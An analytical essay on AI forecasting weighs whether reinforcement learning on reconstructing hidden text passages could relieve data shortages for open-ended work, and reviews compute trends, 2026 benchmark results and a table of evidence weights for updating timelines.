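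Compute can't keep growing at its recent rate forever. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year, about half as fast as the compute for the largest training runs. One such run uses about 2.5% of that capacity. If both trends continued, a single run would need all of it within five to seven years. Epoch AI's analysis of who owns AI compute adds that the top developers' compute has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it, which can't continue indefinitely. New data centers also take time to build, usually one to three years for a very large one, according to Epoch AI, and Meta's Hyperion site will take four or five.

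The gap between checkable and uncheckable work would narrow in this case, but another gap might open between fields, because models would improve fastest in those with the best documents. Lawyers, doctors and scientists publish a great deal of their reasoning, while salespeople and managers write down far less of theirs. Anyone who had expected uncheckable work to delay AGI would shorten their timelines, but the growth of compute would limit the change.

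### If it helps only as an extra stage

In this case, reconstruction keeps a small lead after full post-training, as RLP and RLPT did in their tests, but the benefit stays mostly in fields that already have exams. Only the weak conclusion holds. Developers would get somewhat more from their existing text, but they would still have to buy or build tasks for open-ended work, and compute would limit them much as it does now.

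Ord's figures allow a very rough estimate of how much RL compute such a lead represents. In OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times as much RL compute raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a three-point lead would equal the gain from using about 1.5 times as much RL compute. If RL compute grew 4.5-fold a year, that increase would take about three months. The leads came from smaller models and other tests, so the true figure could be several times larger or smaller, but the gain would still occur only once.

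Even that gain may not shorten a forecast based on trends. The trend in coding ability already includes many improvements of this size, and forecasters who extend it assume more will follow, of which reconstruction would be one. The gap in ability between checkable and uncheckable work would stay about the same, or widen if mathematics and code gained the most.

### If it fades at scale

Reconstruction could also work for small models and then stop helping. The existing experiments are too small and too short to rule this out. Shen and colleagues mention earlier work in which performance during RL follows an S-shaped curve and then levels off. They point out that nobody can reliably locate the ceiling from the early part of the curve, and most of their own runs covered only that part. The reconstruction papers report runs of a few hundred to a few thousand steps, so steady improvement in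 them is poor evidence about runs 100 times longer.

The consequences depend on why the benefit fades. Strong models might run out of passages that are hard for them but still possible to infer. The limits on text and tasks would then remain, and developers would depend more on purchased tasks, live environments and recordings of people at work. Forethought calculates that recording 1,000 people for four months would yield about 300 years of experience in a job. Models would probably continue to improve fastest on tasks where programs can check the answers, so the gap between those tasks and others would widen.

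Alternatively, better post-training might teach everything that reconstruction teaches. The lead would then disappear without the model having lost any capability, so this kind of failure is no reason to lengthen a timeline.

Most forecasts would change little even in the first case, because they don't depend on reconstruction in particular. If a forecaster sees three independent ways to overcome a data shortage, including reconstruction, and gives each a 50% chance, the probability that at least one works is 87.5%. Ruling out reconstruction lowers this to 75%. The change is larger for someone who sees few alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support for that view. It warns that synthetic data can degrade models in fields where nobody can check the output, and it calls the use of trained verifiers there "largely theoretical".

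### What the gains of 2026 show

Models have improved very quickly in fields where answers can be checked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that leading systems solved under 2% of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems by mathematicians, when the benchmark came out in 2024, and that GPT-5 later solved about 25%. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of the hardest problems. OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It had first treated a model as "High" seven months earlier.

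Progress in software also came faster than most of the surveyed forecasters expected. In April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the longest coding task, measured by the time it takes a skilled person, that models could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks.

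Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) makes the bolder prediction that, by the end of 2026, models will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the tasks need few new ideas and the results are easy to check. It expects 90% reliability only on tasks that would take a person hours or days at most.

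The evidence on open-ended work is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit. The AI Futures Project mentions more favorable preliminary results, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", the ability to judge which research is worth doing. But the tasks in that test had verifiable answers, so it didn't measure quite the same thing as open-ended research.

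Ordinary RLVR would produce a wide gap between coding and open-ended research ability, so a wide gap wouldn't show whether developers use reconstruction as an extra stage or not at all. A narrower gap wouldn't show that reconstruction was the cause, because developers also train on human preferences, rubrics and purchased office tasks, which could narrow it too.

Experts who study the same AI models credit different causes for the models' improvement. In their newsletter, the analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major gains to more compute for RL. Ord found that most of the improvement from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 to its first reasoning model, Sonnet 3.7, came with chains of thought about 30 times longer. The two explanations overlap, since RL taught the model to use the longer chains. A developer may also change, between releases, the pretraining text, the size of the model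 and the tools it can use. To measure how much any one change contributed, the developer has to train a second model without it and keep everything else the same.

### Whether developers already use it

Large companies know about reconstruction, since researchers at Microsoft, Tencent, NVIDIA and Salesforce developed some of the main methods. The closest known test to a real product applied RLP to an experimental copy of Nemotron Nano 12B v2, separate from the ordinary model.

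Barber and Denain list the industry's sources of tasks as specialized start-ups, data contractors, in-house teams, and software companies that build environments around their own products. They do not mention RL on hidden passages. The nearest example is a set of tasks that Prime Intellect wanted outside developers to build from textbook questions. Forethought describes environments in which a model has to rebuild existing software. This resembles reconstructing a hidden passage, except that the model can run its version to see whether it works.

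These sources neither confirm nor rule out that a released model learned from reconstruction. Developers usually disclose that they use RL, and Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* states that all major general-purpose models are now trained with it to improve their reasoning. Developers disclose much less about the tasks and the amount of compute. Ord notes that OpenAI removed the absolute figures from its chart of RL compute for o1, and Barber and Denain say that some laboratories build tasks themselves partly to keep their training priorities secret. Guo and colleagues were unusually open about DeepSeek-R1, but they trained it before the main reconstruction papers appeared.

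A useful disclosure would include the kinds of text used, the share of training compute spent on reconstruction, and a comparison of the finished model with one trained without it. Without that comparison, the disclosure would show only that a developer thought the method was worth trying.

### Signs that should move a forecaster

A forecaster can weigh new evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the strong conclusion were true than if it were false. This ratio multiplies the odds. Someone who gives the strong conclusion a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the conclusion is true changes them to 10 to 9, or about 53%. The weights below are rough judgments, not measurements:

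| Sign | Effect on the odds of the strong conclusion |
|---|---|
| At equal compute, experts who don't know which model is which prefer reconstruction for open-ended work, even in a field left out of its training text | × 10 |
| The same experts see no difference from continued pretraining or shuffled rewards | ÷ 5 |
| The lead after full post-training holds as model size and RL compute grow a hundredfold | × 3 |
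| The lead disappears over the same range | ÷ 4 |
| Ordinary web text still yields many effective tasks for a leading model | × 2 |
| Almost all effective tasks for a leading model come from textbooks, papers and worked solutions | ÷ 3 |
| A developer discloses reconstruction in a released model, with a comparison that shows a gain in open-ended work | × 4 |
| A developer discloses it without a comparison | × 1.3 |
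| Developers buy fewer tasks in law, medicine and office work while they continue to expand RL | × 1.5 |
| A model sets another record in mathematics, coding or cybersecurity | No change |

The blind comparison is the strongest evidence because it tests open-ended work directly and rules out several other explanations. A lead that survives scaling is weaker evidence, since a useful extra training stage could also produce it. Spending on tasks is weaker still, because developers might buy fewer tasks if another method had replaced them, or keep buying them because they need live environments either way.

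A forecaster should not multiply all the weights together, because some of the signs are correlated. If reconstruction works well, the developer that finds a lasting lead will probably also put the method into a product, so the product adds little evidence beyond the lead. The forecaster can give more weight to signs from separate groups that use different model families.

These weights apply to the proposal, and they affect dates much less. Suppose the forecaster who saw a 30% chance that scarce data would slow the arrival of an automated coder also gave the strong conclusion a 10% chance. If reconstruction would prevent the slowdown whenever that conclusion is true, a favorable blind comparison would lower her probability of a slowdown to about 16% and her expected wait from 25 months to 23.
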